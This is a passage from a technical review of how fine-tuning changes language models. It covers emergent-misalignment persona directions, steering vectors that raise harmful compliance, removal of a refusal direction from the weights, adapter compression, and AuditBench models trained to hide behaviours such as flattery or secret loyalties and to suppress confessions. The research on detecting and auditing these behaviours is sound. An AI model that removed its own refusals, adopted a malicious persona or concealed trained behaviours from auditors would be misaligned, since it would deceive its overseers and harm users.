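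They also estimated a persona direction, the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. For each version they then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations, and the cosine between that shift and the persona direction:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine of shift with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
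| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

Full fine-tuning shifted the activations much further than the rank-one adapter did (a length of 154 versus 88). Ranking these models by the size of the shift would therefore put the least misaligned one above the most misaligned one. Even in the rank-one model, the shift had a cosine of only 0.17 with the persona direction, so only about 3% of its squared length lay along that direction.

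The persona direction's share of the weight updates was smaller still. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of each update to the late layers wrote along this direction, compared with chance. The rank-32 adapter trained on insecure code reached 3.7 times chance, while full fine-tuning and training on secure code reached at most 1.7 times. Activation vectors in this model also have 5,120 entries, so chance is one part in 5,120, and 3.7 times chance is about 0.07% of the update's squared norm.

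The pattern has several limits. These rank-one adapters acted on every linear layer, so the whole change used several hundred directions rather than one. Each adapter in the table comes from a single training run. At a lower learning rate the rank-one adapter learned nothing, and in the 14B and 7B models misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The signs of the cosines are uncertain because Drake and Eberstadt measured the shifts on the same answers they had used to estimate the direction. On independent text every cosine was negative, although full fine-tuning still had the lowest.

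Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an adapter with little capacity lowers its training loss most easily by moving the model towards a malicious persona it already has. An adapter with more capacity can learn to write insecure code without the persona. To test a rival explanation, that the full update was too large to produce misalignment, they penalised distance from the original weights. As they raised the penalty, the model stopped writing insecure code and its answers became more coherent, but the rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. Making the update smaller was therefore not enough to produce misalignment. The test can't show what shrinking the update would do to a model that was already misaligned.

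Training loss doesn't reliably predict how misaligned a model becomes either. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on several kinds of harmful data, and in most runs misalignment grew as the training loss fell. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, however, rank-64 adapters produced less misalignment than rank-one adapters wherever both had learned the task, even though every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-one adapter.

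Training on bad medical advice gave a different result from training on insecure code. It produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time under full fine-tuning and 25% with a rank-32 adapter. The misalignment from full fine-tuning was also spread over many directions. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest components of the update, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more.

A single direction still mattered in that model. Removing its own persona direction from the activations cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. But pushing models away from their persona direction during training raised misaligned answers from 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model, while pushes along random directions did not raise them. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the push by moving the model further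 along the persona direction.

The effect of a direction also depends on the model that receives it. Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona vector from the original instruct model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. When they injected this vector back into that model, 11.5% of its answers were misaligned. Their first direction, injected into the same model at the same norm, produced no misaligned answers out of 800. The first direction did have a small effect on models that shared only their pretraining with the model it came from, where 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

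### Directions that are too short at their natural size

Adding a vector in the right direction to a model's activations can have no effect if the vector is too small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding prompts. They averaged the difference in activations at each layer and added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to four middle layers of the original model. At α = 1, the added vector is the same size as the average difference produced by fine-tuning.

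The test was StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. At α = 1, the steered model gave a coherent harmful answer to one of them (0.32%). At α = 2.5, the rate was 37.4%, about 117 times higher. An effect proportional to the steering vector's length would have grown 2.5 times over that range, and one proportional to the square of its length about six times. At α = 5, the rate was zero, but only because the text was so incoherent that just four answers could be counted.

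The fine-tuned model itself gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests, so its average shift at natural size reproduced almost none of this behaviour. The vector was at some disadvantage in this comparison, because fine-tuning can affect all 64 layers and every token, whereas the team steered only four layers, and only while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens. When the team projected the vector onto smaller numbers of dimensions, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly with the number of dimensions up to about four and levelled off at ten.

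It is less clear that this was emergent misalignment. StrongREJECT measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while Betley's team used answers to harmless questions to distinguish emergent misalignment from a jailbreak. Rao and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. The vector may therefore have weakened refusal at least as much as it caused misalignment. But its effect was not just random disturbance, since vectors from a model trained on secure code caused no comparable rise.

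An independent researcher got a similar result in an experiment on power-seeking. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a manipulative character pursuing influence at work, after filtering out openly malicious ones. The training changed only layers 41 and 53. The researcher tested the model on prompts about five subjects, including group planning, running a gaming guild and AI oversight. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and for open misalignment.

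The fine-tuned model averaged 54 for power-seeking and 46 for misalignment, whereas the original model scored low on both. The researcher took this as evidence that the two traits are separate, but an eight-point gap between scores from the same judge is weak support.

The researcher averaged each model's activations over its own answers at the two trained layers, then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's to get a direction at each layer. Adding these vectors to the original model at their natural size changed almost nothing. The steered model's answers about what it would do as ruler of the world included universal education and action on climate change. Power-seeking scores rose sharply when the vectors were scaled to three and five times their natural size. At five times, many answers mixed public-spirited language with passages about controlling the narrative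 and silencing opponents.

A likely reason for the weak effect here is averaging. Fine-tuned weights can respond differently to each token, as a rank-one adapter does through a·x, but a mean shift keeps only what is common to all tokens. Untrained layers can't explain the weak effect, because the researcher trained and steered the same two layers. The experiment didn't include random vectors of the same length for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect at five times natural size was due to the direction. The two models had also written different answers, so the vectors mix differences between the models with differences between the answers.

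### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning draws on a persona that the model already has, researchers should be able to find the persona without a misaligned model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any further training:

1. Ask the model a question about medicine, finance, sports or code under a neutral system prompt, and save the answer.
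2. Run the model over that same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and once after a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer.
3. At each of 24 middle layers, average the activations over the answer's tokens, and subtract the careful average from the reckless one.
4. Collect the differences for 12 questions in one domain, which gives 12 × 24 = 288 vectors, and keep their four strongest singular directions.

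The answer is identical in both runs, so the difference comes from the information about the writer in the prompts, along with any effect of the prompts' exact wording. For each domain, the four directions span a rank-4 subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space.

Nadaf then compared the subspaces of different domains by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. The measure is 1 for identical subspaces and 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513, so the contrast between a reckless and a careful writer looks similar in medicine and in code.

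When Nadaf repeated the procedure with pairs of styles, such as formal and casual or terse and florid, the similarity score was even higher, at 0.801. A researcher who ranked directions by how consistently they appear across topics would therefore rank style above persona.

The persona directions might therefore be just part of style. To test this, Nadaf merged the four persona subspaces into an eight-dimensional core, did the same for the four style subspaces, and measured how much of the persona core lay inside the style core. The overlap was 18.2%, compared with about 0.16% expected for two random cores, so persona and style are distinct but far from independent. This figure depends on the chosen prompts, and other descriptions of a reckless writer might give a different overlap.

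#### Removing the subspace

For the causal tests, Nadaf built a separate persona subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30) and fixed it before training. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the part of an activation vector h inside it is QQᵀh. Nadaf subtracted this part at every token while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, then stopped subtracting it before testing. Other versions made the same subtraction in a model that was already misaligned, or removed the subspace from the weight gradients. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

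| What Nadaf removed the subspace from | No removal | Random subspace | Persona subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout training | 27.7% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Activations of a trained model, while it answers | 27.9% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| Weight gradients, throughout training | 26.7% | not tested | 26.6% |

The first row averages three training runs and 2,100 answers per condition. With the persona subspace removed, no answer to any group of test questions was misaligned. The random subspace had the same rank and was removed at the same layers, but removing it probably took away much less of the activations. A random four-dimensional subspace holds about 0.08% of an activation vector's squared length on average, and Nadaf had found that this model's activations lie along the persona subspace to a measurable degree. The control therefore can't separate the effect of the choice of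 direction from the effect of the amount removed. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace.

The removal also eliminated the behaviour the model had been trained on. The model gave bad advice on 90% of financial test questions without the removal and on none with it, although Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on any loss of the trained behaviour. Giving reckless financial advice may be part of the same disposition as the broader misalignment, so that removing one removes both. Or the model may have lost its ability to take on any bad character. Nadaf's data can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the task score used the same alignment ratings as the main test.

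Another worry is that the removal damaged the model's ordinary assistant character, because the subspace overlaps with a direction linked to that character (average cosine 0.565). When Nadaf took out the overlap and repeated the experiment, misaligned answers again fell to zero.

Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model cut misaligned answers by only about a third. These directions seem to matter more while the model is learning the behaviour than afterwards, though removing them at answer time may just be a weaker intervention.

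#### Adding the subspace

Nadaf also steered the original model, with no fine-tuning, along the strongest persona direction at each of the three layers. The push is given as a share of a typical activation vector's length:

| Length of push | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Average alignment score (0 to 100) | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 94.0 | 0% |
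| 15% | 0.3% | 90.9 | 0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 79.9 | 0% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 61.5 | 0% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 38.8 | 0% |

The strongest of these pushes made the model more misaligned than fine-tuning had, and at least 98% of its answers were still coherent. The pushes along the random direction were the same length, so the evidence that direction made the difference is much cleaner here than in the removal test.

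The length of the push also mattered. A push of 10% of the typical length produced no misaligned answers, and one of 15% produced almost none. This apparent threshold comes partly from the scoring, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 points. The average alignment score fell more smoothly as the push grew. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

#### The null result in the weights

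For the test on weight gradients, Nadaf trained adapters only on the two kinds of matrix that write each layer's results into the activations. At every step, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the gradient so that these matrices could not learn to write directly along it. Misalignment hardly changed, and the model learned the financial task just as well.

A likely explanation is that training can reach the persona indirectly, by making a matrix write along some other direction that later layers convert into the persona directions. Subtracting the subspace from the activations blocks both the direct and indirect routes, at least at the three layers where Nadaf did this, but filtering the gradient blocks only the direct one. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so the null result is best compared with its own control. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the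 gradient inside the subspace, misaligned answers fell to 11.5% and the model learned only about half of the task.

Nadaf found the same difference between weights and activations in adapters that other researchers had already trained to be misaligned. The persona component made up 0.3% of the weight change, and deleting it did not reduce misalignment. This small part of the weight change was therefore unimportant for the behaviour, even though the same directions had a strong effect in the activations.

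### Doubts about how robust the effect is

Nadaf's results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, in which the original effect is weak. Betley's team found that insecure code causes much less misalignment if the training data present it as material for a security course. In Nadaf's runs, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, so the expected difference was missing or reversed.

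Insecure code did have a larger effect on a more sensitive measure, Nadaf's calculation of how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. But the difference between the two versions was only about 7% of their shared effect, and ordinary harmless chat data had a larger effect than either.

Rao and colleagues found that response length can distort the results. They trained models on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched the lengths, the second round could make the models misaligned again. The apparent resistance had come from the difference in length. That difference does not explain the original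 misalignment, which arose before any training on safe answers.

Earlier work had reported that the adapter's vectors turn abruptly at about the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, although the model's behaviour changed in those too. A sudden change in an adapter's direction is therefore not a dependable sign of a change in behaviour.

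The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. It fell for both conversions, so the rewriting itself may have weakened the examples, apart from any effect of the format.

Li and colleagues also found that the direction associated with misalignment can differ with the training data. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

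Nadaf's work provides only limited evidence for a single shared persona. Nadaf found that misaligned models' activations shift in nearly the same direction, but those models had all learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found close agreement among such models. Nadaf's evidence that code shares the persona comes from prompting the original model, not from fine-tuning it on code. Drake and Eberstadt found only partial overlap between their persona directions for code, medicine, finance and sports. After they corrected for activations varying more in some directions than in others, the highest cosine similarity was 0.27, between code and medicine.

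Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation and describe emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less malicious on prompts further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which usually gives a stronger correlation than single prompts would. Zhang and colleagues also used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would become, and could predict 20% to 50% of the variation.

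Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, distance from the training data should not matter. When they told four original models to act evil through the system prompt, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so distance does not distinguish fine-tuning from a prompted persona in that model.

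## Adapter compression: equal-sized weight changes with unequal effects

Separately trained models, like those Drake and Eberstadt compared, differ in much more than the size of their fine-tuning changes. David and colleagues avoid this problem by compressing a single trained adapter in several ways. Each copy's weights differ from the original's by a known amount, and each copy keeps some share of what the adapter learned. If size were a good guide to importance, the copies with smaller weight differences would keep more.

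### The behavioural rate

The team trained low-rank adapters, usually of rank 16, on frozen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They then stored each adapter's numbers with fewer bits, loaded the compressed file back into the frozen model and tested it without further training. They define the rate r as the size of the file in bits divided by the number of values in the original adapter. The retained gain at that rate is:

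Retain(r) = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L_raw)

L₀ is the base model's loss (its prediction error) on examples kept out of training, L_raw is the loss with the full adapter, and Lᵣ is the loss with the compressed one. Suppose training lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.60 and compression raises it to 0.64. The compressed adapter then retains 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the gain. The retained gain can exceed 100% if compression lowers the loss further.

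The behavioural rate, R*(0.90), is the lowest rate tested at which the adapter retains at least 90% of its gain. It depends on the compression method, so it is not a theoretical minimum. It also depends on the base model. Keeping 90% of the gain from the same mathematics data took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

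Weight error could not explain why some training sets needed more bits than others. At a fixed rate, the error was the same to within 1% for adapters trained on five different datasets, although their behavioural rates differed. The size of the learned gain was also a poor predictor (correlation −0.31 across 24 training conditions).

### Two schemes with nearly equal error

The clearest counterexample to ranking weight changes by size comes from Mistral 7B adapters trained on mathematics. The full adapters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, by 61.5 points. Two schemes compressed them to about one bit per value.

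The uniform scheme treats every row of the adapter's matrices alike. At one bit, it replaces each value in a row with one of two nonzero numbers fitted to that row. The adaptive scheme varies the number of bits per row to minimise the total squared error in the weights for a given file size. It can give a row no bits, which sets the whole row to zero.

The table adds three comparisons. The relative weight error is the typical error divided by the typical size of the weights, and the last column gives the share of the gain in GSM8K accuracy that survived.

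| Scheme | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruder scheme that rounds small values to zero | 0.63 | 0.881 | 61.1% |
| Adaptive, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.537 | 2.6% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.563 | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, must keep every row | 1.03 | 0.561 | 85.9% |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.314 | 98.6% |

The adaptive scheme had a slightly smaller error than the uniform one (0.54 against 0.56) but kept 3% of the gain, while the uniform scheme kept 86%. Even the crudest scheme, with an error of 0.88, kept 61%.

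A small example shows why the adaptive scheme drops rows. Going by the errors in the table, one bit per value leaves about 32% of a row's squared length as error (0.563²), and two bits leave about 10%. Suppose two rows have the same number of values and squared lengths of 10 and 1. Coding both at one bit leaves an error of 0.32 × 11, or about 3.5. Deleting the short row and using its bits for the long one leaves an error of 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 2.0. The second option has the smaller error and uses no more bits, so the scheme deletes the short row without taking into account what that row does for the model.

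The dropped rows seem to be the cause. When the team made the adaptive scheme keep every row, it retained 85.9% of the gain at nearly the same rate. Such short rows may matter because of how adapters are initialised. Training normally starts with one of the two thin matrices at zero and the other at random values. The matrix that started at zero may still have the smaller entries after training, but the adapter does nothing without it.

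Weight error is a better guide within a single scheme. As the uniform scheme went from one bit to two and then three, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.31 and then 0.18, and the retained gain rose from 86% to 99% and then nearly 100%. Adding bits to the uniform scheme shrinks the errors everywhere at once, whereas the adaptive scheme moves them from some rows to others.

The error's location in the network also matters. The team kept the total number of bits fixed and lowered the precision mainly in the first, middle or last third of the layers. Lowering it in the last third did the most harm. The weight update was about equally large in every layer, but the shift it caused in the activations grew towards the end of the network. Here the size of the activation shift would have been a better guide than the size of the weight update.

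### Compression that repairs a corrupted adapter

Compression can also improve an adapter if it removes something harmful. To test this, the team trained adapters on 32,000 mathematics problems, each with the correct final answer but a worked explanation from a different problem. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% without an adapter and 23.7% with one of these adapters. The team then removed half of the adapter's 16 components and stored the rest at one bit per value, which raised accuracy to 82.9%, close to the 83.2% achieved with an adapter trained on the correct explanations.

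Recovery was weaker in the smallest models. In a version of the experiment that kept only the strongest component at one bit, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 17.4% to 71.0%, well above its 60.4% without an adapter. Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 9.4% to 25.0%, barely above its original 23.0% and far below the 45.2% it reached with clean training.

To locate the damage, the team split the corrupted adapters into their 16 singular directions, ordered by strength, and tested every set of consecutive directions at full precision. The strongest directions reduced accuracy, a middle group improved it, and the weakest had little effect. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, sets that included the strongest direction averaged 24.0% on 128 problems, against 25.0% for the model without an adapter. Sets starting between the second and ninth directions averaged 28.7% to 31.8%, which is only about five to nine more correct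 answers than the model gave without an adapter.

A researcher who sorted the weight changes in these adapters by size would therefore have found the harmful part quickly, but would have missed the useful part if they had looked only at the largest changes.

#### How much is due to shrinking

One-bit storage also makes an update smaller, so the recovery might come from the loss of length alone. The team tested several other ways of cutting down the corrupted Qwen2.5-7B adapters:

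| What remains of the adapter | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 77.6% |
| Everything, full precision | 23.8% |
| Everything, 1 bit per value | 65.1% |
| Strongest component only, full precision | 42.8% |
| Strongest component only, 1 bit per value | 83.2% |
| Everything except the strongest component | 30.9% |
| A random rank-one projection, full precision | 80.1% |
| Everything, shrunk to the norm of the strongest component | 23.9% |

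The strongest component lowered the model's score by 35 points at full precision, but at one bit it raised the score above the original. The team recovered most of this improvement by keeping the component at full precision and multiplying it by a number below one. The component was therefore harmful because of its length as well as its direction.

This can happen when a step helps over the first part of its length but hurts over the rest. In the second-order approximation, if a step helps most at a fraction α* of its full length, it improves on the base model at any fraction below 2α*. With α* = 0.2, the step helps below 40% of its length and hurts at 100%.

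Shrinking explains only part of the result. A one-bit component still did slightly better than a rescaled one of the same norm. Training also mattered, since adapters trained with only one component reached about 60% after compression, while those trained with 2 to 16 reached 78% to 81%.

The last row of the table is only weak evidence against shrinking. The strongest of 16 components must hold at least a sixteenth of the squared norm, so this control shortened the adapter by a factor of four at most, and probably by much less. The model probably recovered under the random projection because that projection kept so little of the adapter that it nearly restored the original model.

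#### Predicting the rate from length

For ordinary adapters too, length turned out to be a good predictor of how far the team could compress them. Storing a fraction p of an adapter's components at one bit costs about p bits per value. It affects behaviour roughly as if someone had multiplied the whole update by pγ, where γ measures how much one-bit storage shortens the update along its original direction. If α₉₀ is the smallest multiple of the update that still keeps 90% of the gain, then:

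R*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀ / γ

Suppose an adapter keeps 90% of its gain when shortened to 0.3 times its length, and one-bit storage shortens it to 0.6 times. Storing half of its components at one bit each, or 0.5 bits per value overall, should then be enough to keep 90% of the gain. Across 42 adapters on five base models, this rule's typical error was 0.068 bits per value. David and colleagues devised the rule after measuring those rates, so it has not yet been used to predict a rate in advance.

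The rule works because it changes only the norm of an update whose direction is fixed. Comparing adapters with different directions is harder, even at equal norm. On mathematics harder than GSM8K, the compressed corrupted adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy, while a clean adapter kept 44%. Matching their norms did not remove the difference.

Part of that loss may be due to the format of the model's answers. On multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, the clean adapter lowered the model's accuracy from 55.6% to 1.1%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering with a letter.

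### Random and chosen subsets of an adapter

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, restricted what training could change, whereas David and colleagues removed parts of a finished adapter. They froze the thin matrix that starts at random values and trained only a fixed number of entries in the one that starts at zero. They picked these entries either at random or by the size of each entry's average gradient, computed over about 50 training examples before training began.

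They then trained base versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The subsets held 10,000 entries for the smallest model and 50,000 for the others, less than 1% of the adapter in each case.

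| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 17.4% | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy, random entries | 18.8% | 51.0% | 55.2% |
| Accuracy, chosen entries | 43.6% | 60.4% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy, full adapter | 41.4% | 62.6% | 74.6% |
| KL divergence from base model, random entries | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| KL divergence from base model, chosen entries | 0.324 | 0.339 | 0.145 |

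The random entries moved by a similar total amount, measured by the norm of the trained values times the adapter's multiplier, but their effect on the model's predictions was 18 to 81 times smaller. Sehanobish and Lovering measured this effect as a divergence while the models read the text of 100 problems, so the figures don't cover the answers, though the accuracy scores fit the same pattern.

Scaling up random subsets of the 1.5B model's adapter did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. Researchers varied the multiplier from 32 to 4,096, and accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 9.8%, close to its starting value. The random subsets apparently did not point in a relevant direction, unlike the insecure-code steering vector, which worked once researchers scaled it up.

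They attribute this to the noisy gradients of reinforcement learning. For the 1.5B model on mathematics, gradients at different training steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so most entries were pushed one way and then another. These entries can end up some distance from zero without having moved in a useful direction. Only entries with a consistent gradient build up a useful change.

With supervised fine-tuning, the cosine similarity was 0.76 and the choice of entries hardly mattered. After training on general instructions, the 1.5B model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 61.6% with random entries, 61.9% with chosen entries and 62.4% with the full adapter. Random entries also did better under reinforcement learning when the model had already been instruction-tuned. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 50.2% on MATH-500 with random entries, almost the same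 as with chosen ones.

Sehanobish and Lovering also checked how far the chosen high-scoring entries move when the whole adapter is free to train. Their average squared movement was 1.35 to 2.05 times that of random entries under reinforcement learning, but only 0.24 to 0.46 times under supervised fine-tuning. Sorting a finished adapter's entries by size would therefore favour these entries after reinforcement learning and pass over them after supervised fine-tuning.

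The score does identify entries that matter to a finished adapter's accuracy, at least after reinforcement learning. When the pair deleted entries from fully trained adapters, accuracy fell faster if they started with the highest-scoring entries than if they deleted at random. The largest gap was 12.2 points, in a 7B model whose adapter had added 21.6 points. For this test they mainly used a related score, the average squared gradient.

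### Refusals that return while the edit stays in place

A model's behaviour can also change a lot while the weight change that is supposed to control it stays almost the same. Glass, Tucker and colleagues found this in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026).

They began by removing each model's tendency to refuse. To do this they estimated a refusal direction d, of length one, from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then edited the matrices that write into the activations:

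W′ = W − a·d dᵀW

With a = 1, the edited matrix's output has no component along d. The team used this full removal for the three Llama models and partial removal, tuned layer by layer, for the other two.

Next they fine-tuned all the weights of the edited models on 262,144 examples of ordinary instruction data. Roughly 0.1% of the examples, or about 260, contained a refusal. The average share of harmful requests that the models refused was:

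- 90% originally,
- 6% after the edit, and
- 61% after fine-tuning the edited models.

Fine-tuning had undone 69% of the edit's effect, averaged over the models. In SOLAR-10.7B it undid all of it.

Although the behaviour returned, the edited matrices regained an average of only 1.0% of their original strength along d in these runs, and 0.4% across all 20 runs in the study. The other runs used a second edit, which made answers shorter, and a second kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Across the 20 runs, the correlation between how much of the behaviour returned and how much of the edit was reversed was 0.23, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few runs.

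In these runs, fine-tuning changed the weights along the refusal direction d about 2.5 times as much as along a random direction, but the change had a different pattern from the one the edit had removed. In the Llama models with full removal, the cosine similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.071, so only about 0.5% of the new change's squared length went towards restoring the old weights.

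Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered by some other route, though they did not trace it. Fine-tuning may have led the models to carry the refusal signal along other directions, much as Nadaf's models became misaligned even when training could not write directly along the persona directions. Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices they had edited, so larger changes elsewhere could have restored the refusals. Their result is weak evidence that a small total change restored the behaviour. It is better evidence that looking for a safety edit in the weights is a poor way to check whether it still works, because the edit was still almost entirely there when the models had gone back to refusing.

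The training data probably affected how much of the behaviour returned. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset, which gave the models no refusals to copy, undid only 2% of the edit's effect on refusals.

### When the largest weight changes carry most of the effect

Sorting weight changes by size worked well in an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models to report accurately whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. The model answered the question in one conversation and said whether it knew the answer in a separate one.

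The score, d′, compares how often the model claims to know when its answer is right (H) with how often it claims to know when its answer is wrong (F):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model whose claims are unrelated to its answers scores zero. Because the score compares two rates, a model can't raise it just by saying yes more often.

The team then ranked every individual weight by how much it had changed, and added only the largest changes to the original model:

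| Model | d′ before training | With the top 10% of changes | With all changes | Share of the gain from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 83% |

Park and colleagues also added the 1.5B model's changes in the opposite order, starting with the smallest. The smallest 60% had almost no effect, and most of the improvement came with the largest 30%. They suggest that the model may have a specialised subnetwork for knowing what it knows, although the most-changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the network.

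A simpler explanation is that the top 10% made up a large part of the total change. The team used an evolution strategy, which works without gradients. In each of 750 rounds, it adds random noise to every weight in 32 copies of the model, scores the copies, and moves the model towards the noise in the copies that scored better. With so few copies and more than a billion weights, most of any one weight's movement is probably leftover noise. The changes should therefore roughly follow a bell curve, in which the largest 10% make up about 44% of the squared norm and the smallest 60% make up only 13%.

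The subsets in this experiment therefore differed greatly in size, whereas David and colleagues compared errors of 0.54 and 0.56, and Sehanobish and Lovering compared subsets with similar norms. If the weights in each group are about equally useful per unit of change, the group with the larger norm will have the larger effect. The top 10% accounted for more than 44% of the gain, but the score levels off as more changes are added, which inflates the share of whichever changes come first. A fairer test of whether these weights are special would compare them with a random tenth of the changes, scaled up to the same norm.

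The training method may also help explain why size worked here. The evolution strategy adds equally strong noise to every weight, so a weight moves unusually far either by chance or because moves in that direction repeatedly coincided with better scores. The other three studies trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Under AdamW, a weight with a small, steady gradient can move as far as one with a large, steady gradient, even though it affects the training loss much less. This may partly explain why, in Sehanobish and Lovering's supervised runs, the entries with the largest gradients did not move furthest.

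## AuditBench: hidden behaviours in the largest singular directions

Park and colleagues ranked a model's individual weights by how much each had changed, but researchers can also rank whole directions of a weight change by size. On the AuditBench benchmark, keeping only the largest direction of the change in each matrix often made a model reveal a behaviour that its developers had trained it to hide.

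### Splitting a weight change into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight change as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece acts like a rank-one adapter with input direction v, output direction u and strength σ. The strongest piece comes first. Every u and v has length one. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors.

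Suppose the singular values are 10, 3 and 2. The squared Frobenius norm is 100 + 9 + 4 = 113, so the stable rank is 113/100 = 1.13. The first direction accounts for 100/113, or about 88%, of the squared norm. This share is always one divided by the stable rank.

Deleting the other two directions leaves a rank-one matrix, and no other rank-one approximation captures more of the squared norm. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, which *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) applies to fine-tuning. The theorem concerns only size, so it doesn't guarantee that the truncated change affects behaviour as the full one does.

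### The benchmark

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many answers, while others, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only in certain contexts. All the models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

The team trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a rank-64 adapter. They trained one set of models on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They trained the other set on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.

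Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked about it. The team therefore collected prompts that led to confessions, used a language model to rewrite the answers without them, and trained a second adapter on the results. One version of this training taught the model only to imitate the rewritten answers, while the other also pushed it away from the original confessions and hid the behaviours better. The team then added the second adapter to the first. Combining 14 behaviours, two kinds of data and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models. The team also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B.

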